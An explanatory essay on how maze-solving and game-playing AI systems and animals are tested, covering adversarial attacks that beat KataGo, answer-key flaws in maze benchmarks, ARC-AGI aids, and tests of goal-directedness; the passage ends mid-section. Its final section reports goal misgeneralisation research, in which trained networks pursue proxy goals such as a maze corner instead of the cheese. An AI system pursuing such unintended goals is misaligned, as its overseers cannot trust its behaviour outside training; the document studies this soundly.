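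A less accurate forecast can be more useful if it is more consistent. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest average error, but its predicted track jumped back and forth between runs. The centre's forecasters moved their track steadily east. They knowingly give up some accuracy for consistency, because it is hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that changes every six hours.

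### Beating a superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture groups of their opponent's stones by surrounding them. Programs have played it better than any person for about a decade. But *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple way to beat KataGo, the strongest program available to the public.

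Researchers trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker learned to let KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. It then surrounded the ring from outside and captured the whole ring before KataGo could rescue it. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and still won 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

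The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. Its skill is limited to exploiting one opponent's weakness and similar weaknesses in a few other programs. Human experts who studied its strategy could also use it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the encircling attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

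- **More examples.** The retrained KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But with some further training, the attacker won 92 per cent of games, using only a slight variation on its strategy. Another attacker won 56 per cent against a stronger version from May 2024, even when KataGo searched deeply.
- **An arms race.** The researchers trained a defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. A new attacker then won 81 per cent of games against the final defender, after using less than 5 per cent as much computing power in training.
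- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's network processes the board through small overlapping patches. The team replaced it with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Encircling attacks beat that too.

*ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that combines the two designs and greatly reduces the original attacker's success rate, which had been about 70 per cent. But the retrained KataGo also held up against the original attacker and then lost to a new one, so a defence needs to be tested against an attacker that has had the chance to adapt to it.

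People find the variations on the attack very similar and about equally easy to stop. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning that, in general, an opponent can surround a ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect this is because KataGo trained against itself, and a copy of KataGo would hardly ever play this way.

KataGo is still a strong player. The attackers searched for a flaw with unlimited access to a copy of the program, so their win rates don't measure how often KataGo blunders in ordinary games. But its superhuman results came from ordinary games, and those games didn't reveal a mistake that an amateur could avoid.

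### Learning mazes from a thousand examples

In 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with 27 million parameters. It learned to find the shortest path through 30-by-30 mazes from only 1,000 solved examples. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which did better with 7 million parameters. Large language models of the time had thousands of times as many parameters.

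Both networks work by repeatedly revising an answer. TRM keeps three sets of numbers: x represents the maze, y the current answer and z the working, much like notes on scrap paper. In the paper's main setting, it proceeds like this:

1. The network receives x, along with fixed starting values for y and z.
2. It calculates a new z from x, y and the old z. It does this six times in a row.
3. It calculates a new y from the old y and the latest z.
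4. It goes through steps 2 and 3 three times in all, which makes 21 passes through the same small network.
5. It keeps the latest y and z and starts again from step 2, for up to 16 rounds.
6. The final y is converted into a grid with the route marked on it.

During training, a program compares the network's answer, y, with the correct one after each round and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, so the network learns to improve on whatever answer it has, including a wrong one. By the end of a test, the network has made 336 passes, which lets it perform a long calculation with few parameters. On Sudoku, a four-layer network, which has more parameters, did worse than a two-layer one, apparently because it fitted the 1,000 training puzzles too closely.

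The test consists of another 1,000 mazes, each with a shortest path more than 110 squares long. HRM solved 74.5 per cent of them and TRM 85.3 per cent. A network the same size as HRM, trained on the same examples but answering in a single pass, solved none. The language models in the comparison, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7, also solved none.

### A flaw in the answer key

According to *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026), some mazes in this test have as many as ten billion shortest paths, because they contain open areas that a path can cross in many ways. The answer key gives only one shortest path for each maze, and a network gets no credit for any other. To get a high score, a network must therefore learn both how to find a shortest path and which one the program that wrote the key would output.

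Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, found that this had also spoiled some of the training examples. To make more practice mazes, TRM's code rotates and reflects each original along with its marked path. The marked path is still a shortest path, but often not the one that the program that produced the key would have chosen. Suppose the program always goes right before going down when both orders are equally short. In a mirror image of the maze, the marked path goes left before going down, and after a quarter turn it may go down first.

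When Glass and colleagues corrected the paths, TRM's best result rose to 94.5 per cent. The published score had understated the network's skill because it also depended on an arbitrary rule for choosing between equally short paths. Mazes with exactly one shortest path avoid this problem, and solving them takes far fewer than 7 million parameters. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* reports that networks with between 9,000 and 128,000 parameters solved, on average, about 99 per cent or more of these mazes.

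### What happens inside the network?

A high score doesn't show how a network finds the path. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) investigated how HRM does it by interfering with its calculations. HRM updates one set of internal numbers often (the fast set) and another less often (the slow set), and it uses the slow set to produce its answer.

The path is largely settled after the first update of the slow set, which fits the fact that the network receives the whole maze at once. To find out where the unfinished path is stored, the researchers replaced one set of numbers with the corresponding set from a different maze. Replacing the fast set from the fourth round onwards reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points. Replacing the slow set made little difference until the last round, when the network uses it to write out the answer. So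 the fast set seems to store the path while the network works on it.

Rodrigues and Kang also trained simple detectors to read information from these numbers. One could tell with about 96 per cent accuracy whether the network's path was valid. But when the researchers removed the pattern that a detector relied on, the effect was no greater than when they removed a random one. Information can be present in a network without the network using it, so the detector's accuracy does not show that the network checks its own path.

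The study narrows down where the work happens, but doesn't identify a procedure like Lee's numbering of the squares. HRM may have learned either a general method or a large collection of shortcuts that suit mazes of this kind, and one way to tell is to test it on mazes of a different kind.

### Larger and differently built mazes

Some networks are much worse at solving mazes even slightly larger than the ones they trained on. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) reports on training T5, an older language model, on 8,000 mazes of 5 by 5 squares. The model found the right path in 81 per cent of new mazes of that size, but only 41 per cent of 6-by-6 mazes and 9 per cent of 9-by-9 mazes.

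In *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026) built a network that copes with much larger changes. It has a small unit on every square of the maze. Each unit takes input only from its own square and the eight around it, and all the units follow the same learned rule. To handle a larger maze, the researchers add more units without further training.

| Network | Smaller mazes | Larger mazes |
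|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on 5 × 5 | 81% (5 × 5) | 9% (9 × 9) |
| DeepThink, an earlier maze network | 99.9% (13 × 13) | 74% (201 × 201) |
| Etcheverry and colleagues' network | 100% (13 × 13) | 100% (201 × 201) |

The last two networks look equally good on 13-by-13 mazes, but their performance differs on mazes with about 240 times as many squares. The newer network is also far smaller, with 10,000 parameters compared with DeepThink's 784,000.

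Information in this network can travel only one square at a time, so the largest mazes take about 13,000 steps. Etcheverry and colleagues watched the units explore many paths at once and then clear the dead ends. They compare this to the slime mould in the original maze experiment and to breadth-first search, the family of methods that includes Lee's procedure. TRM's answers, by contrast, jump between distant parts of the maze and don't seem to grow along the corridors.

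Changing how the walls are laid out is another useful test. *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes a related network that was trained on 30-by-30 mazes from one generator and then tested on 1,000 mazes from another, with different corridors and a different density of walls. Every path was valid, and 99.4 per cent were as short as possible. Shortcuts that work only for the training mazes can't easily explain this result.

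Sometimes this reach comes mainly from the designers. *Metriplector* (2026) presents a network that treats a maze much like an electrical circuit. It learned from 250 small mazes to make corridors conduct freely and walls hardly at all, and to put opposite charges at the start and the goal. One version marked the path perfectly in mazes of 15 by 15 squares but scored only 0.43 out of 1 in mazes of 39 by 39. The designers then gave another version, which also learned from examples, a built-in formula that adjusts the calculation to the size of the maze, and the score on the larger mazes rose to between 0.95 and 0.99.

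Success on new sizes and layouts is good evidence of skill at mazes in general, but no evidence of skill at anything else. A network that solves a maze of 40,000 squares has no way to take a sentence or a chessboard as input.

### Is 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 a sign of broader ability?

Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a separate network from scratch on coloured-grid puzzles, using the same TRM design as the network that solved mazes. It solved 44.6 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the older set of these puzzles. Some far larger language models of early 2025 solved fewer, such as o3-mini-high with 34.5 per cent. TRM's results on ARC-AGI-1 seem to show a much wider range of skill, since each puzzle has its own rule.

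The score also depends on three aids:

- **Variations.** The training program makes 1,000 versions of each puzzle by swapping colours and by rotating, reflecting or shifting the grids. This tells the network, in effect, that such changes leave the rule intact.
- **Identifiers.** Every puzzle has its own label, which the network receives along with the grid. Training attaches a set of learned numbers to each label.
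- **Voting.** In the test, the network answers 1,000 versions of the same puzzle. A program turns the answers back to the original colours and position and picks the most common ones.

In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) measured what voting and identifiers contribute. They used a trained copy of TRM that the ARC Prize Foundation had published, and counted only its top answer to each of 400 puzzles.

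| Identifier | Answers per puzzle | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,000, with a vote | 40% |
| Correct | 1 | 29.25% |
| Blank | 1,000, with a vote | 0% |
| Random | 1,000, with a vote | 0% |

Voting therefore accounts for about a quarter of the score. The team also found that the repeated revision that gives the model its name made little difference in the test. The network solved 38.25 per cent of the puzzles after the first round, and later rounds added only about two percentage points. Revision may still have helped during training.

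The zeros are less damning than they look, because without the right identifier TRM has no way to tell which of hundreds of rules to apply. It learns from a puzzle's examples during training, and in the test it receives only the new grid and the identifier. A person sees the examples and the new grid together, and would also fail if shown only the new grid.

TRM hadn't seen the answers either, since it trained only on the examples every solver is allowed to see. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the identifier works like a key that retrieves a stored rule, though they haven't confirmed this by looking inside the network.

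The zeros do show that the finished network can't work out the rule of a new puzzle by looking at its examples. Someone has to give the puzzle an identifier and train the network on it first. Training on the whole collection took about three days on four powerful processors. If anything deserves credit for learning a new rule from a few examples, it is the network together with its training program, including the variations that people chose to build into that program.

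Chollet, Knoop and colleagues still had good reason to give TRM the competition's first prize for a paper (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). TRM was not trained on language or on puzzles and solutions from the internet. It learned from two or three examples of most rules, plus variations on them, and produced correct answers for many grids it had never seen. Even with one answer per puzzle, it solved 29 per cent. A larger network with similar training that answered in a single pass solved 21 per cent with the usual aids, so TRM's design seems to matter as well as the aids.

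Other results support this defence. CompressARC, which won third prize, has only 76,000 parameters and trains from scratch on one puzzle at a time, with no other data. It solved at least 20 per cent of ARC-AGI-1. Glass and colleagues' simpler version of TRM reached 50 per cent. They also trained one TRM network on six types of pencil puzzle at once, and at its best it solved 76 per cent of the new test puzzles. Its results ranged from about 41 per cent for Sudoku to 96 per cent for shakashaka, in which players shade triangles to leave white rectangles.

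The same small design can learn many kinds of grid puzzle, and one trained network can solve quite a few of them. That is a wider range than any maze solver has. But people still have to supply the training for each new kind of puzzle, and every task so far has been to fill in a grid.

### When a general model meets a maze

GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that did so well on the ARC-AGI-3 games, approached a maze in another way. One of the games resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize describes what Astra did when it could write and run its own programs:

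1. It began by moving around the maze, and wrote a program called maze_solver.py to find routes.
2. It added rules for fighting the guards in a second program, combat_solver.py.
3. It modelled the movements of the patrols in a third, patrol_solver.py.
4. It used a fourth, sync_state.py, to compare its predictions with what actually happened in the game.

The first program is a specialised system, like TRM. On its own, it can only find a route. Astra's ability to write such a program when a game needs one is much broader, because Astra also wrote the programs for guards and patrols. To add patrols to TRM's mazes, someone would have to prepare new solved examples and retrain the network.

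Writing a maze solver is not especially impressive by itself, because Lee published a suitable method in 1961 and Astra's training data almost certainly included many programs that use such a method. The later steps are better evidence of general ability. No one had told Astra how the guards or patrols behaved, so it had to work out their rules from the game, write them as code and check the code. It also wrote a different set of tools for each of the other games, including programs to read the board, search for moves and make plans.

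ARC Prize cautions that these results reflect both the model and its tools. The people who tried the games couldn't run code or even take notes on paper, so their results can't be fairly compared with the model's. A comparison with the maze networks is still possible because they also relied on tools, namely a training program and 1,000 solved mazes that other people had prepared.

A specialised system is still sometimes the better choice. Someone with a million similar mazes to solve would want maze_solver.py or a network with 10,000 parameters, since either could solve them for a tiny fraction of the cost of running Astra. They might need Astra only to write the program, and again if someone added patrols.

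## What behaviour shows that a system pursues a goal?

Two rats can run through a maze with equal speed and accuracy, one because it expects food at the end and the other because it has a habit of turning right. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the route, the position of the food or how much the rats want it, and see whether their behaviour changes to match. Psychologists, engineers and philosophers have proposed several tests of this kind, and many systems pass the lenient ones but fail the strict ones.

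### Reaching the same end by another route

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James took the pursuit of an end, with a choice of means, as the mark of a mind. He compared Romeo with iron filings, which move toward a magnet much as Romeo moves toward Juliet. If a card covers the magnet, the filings stay pressed against the card, but if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds a gate. James made the same comparison between air bubbles and a frog in an upturned jar of water. The bubbles rise and stay trapped, while the frog searches until it finds its way under the rim and out.

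Even a headless frog can switch to another method when its usual one is blocked. If someone puts acid on its right knee, it wipes the acid off with its right foot. If that foot is missing, the frog will often use the left one instead. Two of William James's contemporaries, Pflüger and Lewes, argued that a mechanism would keep moving the stump, so the frog's spinal cord must have a purpose. James reported this argument without endorsing it. The cord might contain a second reflex that takes over when the acid keeps irritating the skin. A change of method is better evidence of a goal when the obstacle is unfamiliar and no ready-made response would deal with it.

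The choice of obstacle matters too, because some obstacles are easy to get round. A stream flows round a boulder, and the oil droplet gets round every wall in the acid maze because the acid has already spread round them. An obstacle is harder if the system must first move away from what attracts it to get past, as the frog did under the jar. Most plasmodia on clean agar did this to escape the U-shaped trap.

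### Correcting errors

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purpose in terms of systems that reduce the gap between the current state and a target.

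*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) developed this into an account of purpose based on negative feedback, in which a system's distance from its goal controls what it does next, in a way that reduces the distance. A torpedo that steers towards its target qualifies. A clock doesn't, although people make clocks for a purpose, because its movement doesn't lead towards a final state. A gun doesn't either, since it works the same way whether or not anyone has aimed it.

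Feedback can also be positive, meaning that a change leads to more of the same change. The widening of a slime mould's tubes is an example, so by Rosenblueth and colleagues' standard it is not a sign of purpose. The way a plasmodium balances its diet is a better candidate, because there is a target ratio of protein to carbohydrate.

A system that fails to reach a goal may still have one, because it may be correcting its errors badly. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills, even though the patient clearly wants to drink. A machine that overcorrects while following a moving light swings in much the same way.

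Rosenblueth and colleagues also distinguish following from predicting. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is about to be, but they saw no evidence that an amoeba does more than follow whatever attracts it.

Their account does not easily cover goals that send no signals. Someone who searches a flat for keys that are at the office gets no feedback from the keys, but is still looking for them. To explain the search, we have to mention what the person wants and where they think the keys are.

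### Does it help to assume a goal?

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can at least sometimes explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. His example is a chess computer. Hardly anyone could predict its next move from the currents in its circuits, but a good player often can by assuming that it wants to win and knows the position. Dennett later called this approach the intentional stance.

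The assumption that a system pursues a goal has to predict its behaviour better than simpler descriptions do. Dennett imagined someone claiming that a lectern wants to stay where it is. This claim correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but we could predict that without assuming that it wants anything.

If we assume that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 °C and believes that it is at 18 °C, we can correctly predict that it will switch the heating on. Dennett was willing to count thermostats as a very simple case of a system with beliefs and desires, with no sharp line between them and us. Many critics think this shows that his standard is too low.

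In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, Bennett (1990) argues that we have no reason to attribute beliefs and desires unless they explain behaviour. He adds that we can't interpret a single episode on its own and need to see how the system responds to a whole class of inputs. That suggests a way to exclude the thermostat, since one short rule, "on below 20 °C, off above it", covers everything it does and beliefs and desires add nothing. A hunting cat waits, stalks, climbs and runs in response to many sights, sounds and smells. No short rule about its movements covers all this, but "it wants to catch the mouse" explains what the responses have in common. Researchers have since turned comparisons like this into mathematical measures of goal-directedness.

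Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* bases goals on self-maintenance rather than prediction. Living things have to keep maintaining themselves, so things can go well or badly for them. A thermostat doesn't maintain itself, which is a reason to deny that the goal is its own. But this difference need not appear in behaviour, because a thermostat that kept its own battery from freezing would switch on and off just like any other.

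The psychologists Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, worry that people attribute intentions far too readily, even to sunflowers that turn towards the light. They think scientists must therefore specify when explaining behaviour by intentions would be wrong.

### Does the animal know what its action does?

In 1990 Heyes and Dickinson proposed a stricter test, under which an animal's action is intentional only if it depends on a belief that the action causes a certain outcome and a desire for that outcome. Experimenters can test for the belief by changing what the action does, and for the desire by changing how much the animal wants the outcome.

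*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the usual way to test whether a rat presses a lever because it believes that pressing brings food. The rat first learns to press the lever for food. The experimenter then provides the same food whether or not the rat presses. If the rat was acting on that belief, it should now press less, and rats do press less.

A harder test reverses the effect of the action. In an experiment by Wayne Hershberger, a food bowl moved away from chicks when they approached it and came closer when they walked away. The chicks kept chasing it and reached the food only about 30 per cent of the time. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff suggested that these successes might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching the bowl works.

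Heyes and Dickinson answer with the record of a single pigeon. It had learned that a small visual signal came before food, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever it pecked. The behaviour went through a cycle:

1. The pigeon pecked, so no food came.
2. The signal stopped predicting food, and the pecking died out.
3. Without the pecking, food followed the signal again.
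4. The signal became attractive again, and the pecking resumed.

The pigeon went through two full cycles in 40 trials. Each time, it started pecking again because of food it had received by *not* pecking. If it had been acting on a belief about what pecking does, it should have learned from this food not to peck.

A thermostat responds to the temperature, but not to the effect that its switching has on the temperature. If an electrician mistakenly connected it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it would respond to a cold room by making the room colder, and would keep doing so indefinitely.

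### Does the animal want the outcome?

To test for the desire, experimenters make the outcome less attractive, a method called outcome devaluation. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson used it with rats in 1981:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received another kind that did not depend on pressing.
2. Away from the lever, the researchers made one of the foods unpleasant by injecting the rats with lithium chloride, which causes sickness, after they had eaten it. For some rats this was the food they had earned by pressing, and for others it was the free food.
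3. The rats then had access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced any food.

The rats pressed less if the sickness had followed the food they used to earn. Sickness alone can't explain this, because the other rats had been sick too. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing now led to food they disliked, because no food came. They must have combined what they had learned separately about pressing producing this food and about no longer wanting it. If the earlier rewards had merely strengthened a tendency to press, both groups should have pressed equally often.

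Failing this test doesn't prove that an animal has no goal, because the experimenter may not have changed what the animal wants. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of rats that have learned to work for sugar water while hungry. If the rats are then made thirsty instead, they work harder for the drink only if they have already tried it while thirsty. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* similarly reports that rats that have been working for food carry on as before when they are no longer hungry, until they have eaten some of the food without being hungry.

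### When an action becomes a habit

In 1982 Adams compared rats that had pressed a lever 100 times for food with rats that had pressed it 500 times. After the food was made unattractive, the first group pressed less than rats whose food was still attractive, but the second group pressed just as much. The second group's pressing had become a habit, which the situation triggers whether or not the animal still wants the outcome. Someone who had watched only the training would have seen the same action in both groups.

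Whether a behaviour becomes a habit depends on more than repetition. Bouton's *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (2021) describes rats that could earn food only while a 30-second tone was playing. When food came during only about half of the tones, the rats were still sensitive to devaluation after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, although about 360 can produce a habit under other conditions. Rats that earned food during every tone did form a habit. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. An unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can make the behaviour goal-directed again.

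It is less clear that repetition alone turns people's actions into habits. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that it did, but *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes five failed attempts to induce habits experimentally. *The evaluation of devaluation* argues that some behaviour in experiments like Tricomi's looked habitual only because the devaluation, which was meant to make the outcome less appealing, had not worked properly. Someone who presses a button that used to provide a snack may be pursuing a goal if they still want the snack. Researchers therefore need to check that the outcome has lost its appeal before they call the behaviour a habit.

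### What does a rat learn in a maze?

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and a third found food only from day 11 onwards. Until then, the third group had made far more errors than the rats fed every day. On day 12, after a single meal in the maze, it made about as few errors as they did.

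One meal could hardly have taught the rats 14 correct turns. The best explanation is that they had learned much of the layout on earlier runs but had no reason to hurry to the end, so their errors on day 10 would have been a poor guide to what they knew. Psychologists call this latent learning. It is like devaluation in reverse, since the end of the maze became more attractive and the rats quickly changed their behaviour to match.

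Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor (2018) combined devaluation with a maze in *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus-maze*. They trained 24 rats to run from a fixed starting point to a junction and turn towards an arm that contained chocolate pellets. A rat could learn where to go or which way to turn. The researchers then started the rats from the opposite side, so that repeating the old turn would take them away from where the pellets had been.

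| Before the test, the rats ate | Went to the old place | Made the old turn |
|---|---|---|
| Their ordinary food | 14 | 10 |
| As many chocolate pellets as they liked | 6 | 18 |

Every rat took the test under both conditions, with no pellets in the maze. Far fewer went to the place where the chocolate had been after they had eaten their fill of it. Kosaki and colleagues conclude that going to the place depends on wanting the food, while making the old turn is a habit. The rats might instead have been avoiding a place they associated with food they had just eaten too much of. The researchers think this unlikely, but such avoidance would also depend on the rats knowing where the food was and how much they wanted it. During training, going to the place and making the turn had led to the same arm and earned the same score.

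### How a slime mould chooses between two strips

Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016) showed in *Decision-making without a brain* that *Physarum* can do more than follow the nearest food. In the two-armed bandit experiment, each of the two strips was made of 31 one-millimetre blocks of agar, some with oats and the rest plain. A camera took a picture every ten minutes for up to two days, and the researchers recorded which strip's end the plasmodium reached first.

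When both strips were equally good, the plasmodia explored them equally. When one had eight food blocks and the other four, they explored about seven blocks on each side and then concentrated on the richer strip. They did much the same with 16 blocks against eight, but their preference was a little weaker with 16 against 11.

Placing the food blocks at random made the task harder, because the poorer strip often looked better at first. The plasmodia explored a bit further but still usually chose the richer strip. They could also pick the richer strip when both had eight food blocks but one contained twice as much oat, so they were not just responding to the number of blocks with food.

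The rule that best fitted this behaviour can be written as

chance of exploring right = R / (R + L)

where R and L are the numbers of food blocks found so far on the right and left, plus one each. If a plasmodium has found three on the right and one on the left, R is 4 and L is 2, so it explores right next with a probability of 4/6, or 67 per cent. If it finds food there, the probability rises to 5/7, or 71 per cent. A rule on which the plasmodium simply moves towards food on the next block fitted poorly.

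This is good evidence that earlier finds affect later choices, but not that the plasmodium expects anything. Its body stretches back along the strips, so it may still be touching the food it found earlier. The rule also omits how much the plasmodium wants the food, so taken literally, it implies that a plasmodium would keep favouring the richer strip even after the food had lost its value, as a rat with a habit does. The experiment did not test this, because the food never lost its value. Reid and colleagues tested each plasmodium only once, and attribute its efficient choices to evolution rather than individual learning.

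### Trade-offs and decoys

The plasmodia that accepted strong light only when the food was at least five times as concentrated were responding to both the benefit and the danger. But a simple attraction to food and aversion to light would produce the same behaviour if the attraction became stronger than the aversion at about that concentration.

A related experiment is harder to explain by what the plasmodium can sense at that moment. Latty and Beekman measured how long plasmodia took to leave a patch of food discs. The discs sat on plastic, which kept the food's chemicals from spreading through the agar. Reid reports that plasmodia stayed longer if they had recently found good food or if the patch was dark.

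Latty and Beekman's decoy experiment shows that plasmodia don't give each option a fixed value. Suppose a plasmodium chooses two options equally often, and its chance of choosing each one is proportional to that option's fixed value. Adding a third, worse option might reduce both shares, say from 50 to 45 per cent, but it could not make the plasmodium choose one of the original two more often than the other. In the experiment, adding a worse option did change the preference between the original two.

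Decoys affect a plasmodium's choices, which makes the intentional stance less useful for predicting what it will do, at least if we assume that it has stable desires. This doesn't show that the plasmodium has no goal, because decoys affect people's choices too, and people clearly have goals.

### Which tests does it pass?

| Test | Result for *Physarum* |
|---|---|
| Getting round an obstacle | Passes with a U-shaped barrier and a simple labyrinth, but does badly in a labyrinth with long dead ends |
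| Correcting errors | Probably passes when balancing its diet |
| Predicting events | Slows down when a regular cold spell is due; no known test with a moving source of food |
| Choosing consistently | Fails when there is a decoy |
| Responding to a change in what its action does | No known test |
| Outcome devaluation | No known test |
| Latent learning | No known test |

Reid's 2023 review of cognition in *Physarum* describes no experiment of the last three kinds. The original maze experiment doesn't show latent learning, even though the plasmodium occupied the whole maze before any food appeared. Its body was still in every corridor when the food arrived, so it didn't have to remember the layout. Tolman and Honzik's rats, by contrast, started each day at the entrance and had to rely on what they had learned.

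Taking the intentional stance, we can predict many of the plasmodium's choices by assuming that it wants food and avoids light. But short rules about attraction, repulsion and earlier finds also predict many of them. The case for attributing a desire to the plasmodium would be much stronger if it passed a devaluation test.

### A devaluation test for a slime mould

Making a food unpleasant by following it with something harmful, as Adams and Dickinson did, would work only if plasmodia can learn to connect the two, and there is no good evidence that they can. The way they balance their diet offers an alternative. A plasmodium that has just eaten a lot of protein should have less use for protein-rich food. The experiment could go like this:

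1. Choose a protein-rich food and a carbohydrate-rich food that plasmodia like about equally. Put each on plastic at the end of a separate agar bridge, so that its chemicals can't spread along the bridge.
2. Mark the two bridges with different harmless chemicals, and swap the chemicals for half of the plasmodia.
3. Let each plasmodium cross both bridges several times, on fresh agar each time so that old slime can't affect its route.
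4. Move the plasmodia to separate dishes. Let half of them feed on the protein-rich food for several hours, and the other half on the carbohydrate-rich food.
5. Offer some plasmodia from each half both foods directly, to check that they now prefer the one they haven't just eaten.
6. Give the rest a choice between two fresh, marked bridges with no food at either end.

If plasmodia cross a bridge to reach a particular food, they should favour the bridge that used to lead to the food they now need. If training has only strengthened a tendency to cross, they should choose both bridges about equally often. The test should offer only these two options, because a third might act as a decoy.

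The plasmodia would also choose the two bridges equally often if they had never learned which bridge led to which food. The researchers should therefore begin with a simpler experiment, in which one marked bridge leads to food and the other to nothing. If trained plasmodia show no preference when the food is gone, there is no point in going on to the original experiment. At the fifth junction in Kippenberger and colleagues' maze, the preference for the left disappeared when the oats were gone, which suggests that this could easily happen.

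The training should also be fairly short. As with Adams's rats, a plasmodium that failed after long training might have passed if the researchers had tested it sooner.

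## How can one find out which goal a trained network has learned?

If the cheese in every training maze lies in the top right corner, a network that goes for the cheese and a network that goes for the corner earn the same reward. Neither a perfect score nor more mazes of the same kind will show which goal a network has learned. Researchers had the same problem with the rats in the plus-maze until they started them from the opposite side. They can also change individual numbers inside a network and see how this affects its route.

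The problem is common in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to reward. The reward depends only on what the program does, so two goals that lead to the same actions produce the same reward.

### When the cheese moves

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger suggested studying this question with a maze. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) reported such an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a network on randomly generated mazes with a piece of cheese always in the upper right corner, then tested it with the cheese placed at random. The network still found its way through mazes it had never seen, but it went to the corner instead of the cheese.

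Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The network keeps its skill in the new situation but does not pursue the intended goal. If it had got stuck against a wall instead, it would have lost the skill, and nobody could say much about its goal.

A network can also learn to pursue a colour rather than a shape. The team trained one to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. In another maze, a network earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the team instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the network went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

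A well-known example comes from the video game CoinRun, in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When it was placed elsewhere, the network usually ran past it to the end. The network might have learned to move right or to reach the wall at that end, so researchers tested which by making the wall passable. The network ran through it in all 114 cases, which suggests it had learned to move right. Yet the part of the program that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin from the part that chooses moves.

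Langosco and colleagues expect a network to learn such a substitute goal when that goal is easier to learn than the intended one or brings more frequent feedback. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them caring more about food and love.

More varied training helps only if it separates the possible goals. The maze layouts already varied endlessly, but the cheese was always in the same place. The team let the cheese appear anywhere within a square region in the corner and enlarged the region for each new network. The networks got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept relying on its old location until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that varying the coin's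 position within the last fifth of each level was enough for a network to learn to find coins anywhere.

Later researchers have also tried changing the training method. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a program that learned to go for the coin by continuing to learn on the new levels, without any information about reward there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the cheese mazes again. If the cheese is outside the corner in only 1 per cent of mazes, a network that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 per cent of its average reward, so ordinary training does little to correct this. Minimax regret training instead aims to shrink the largest gap between the reward a network gets and the best it could have got, so even a few mazes with the cheese elsewhere can strongly affect what the network learns.

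These remedies only work if someone anticipates the confusion, or at least includes a few mazes that expose it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive mathematical limits on how well anyone can predict what a system will do in new situations from its past behaviour alone. These limits, which apply even if we assume that a model of the world guides the system, are one reason to look inside the network.

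### Changing one number in 32,768

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The network has 3.5 million parameters and was trained in mazes with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares. They ran it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner diverged at some square.

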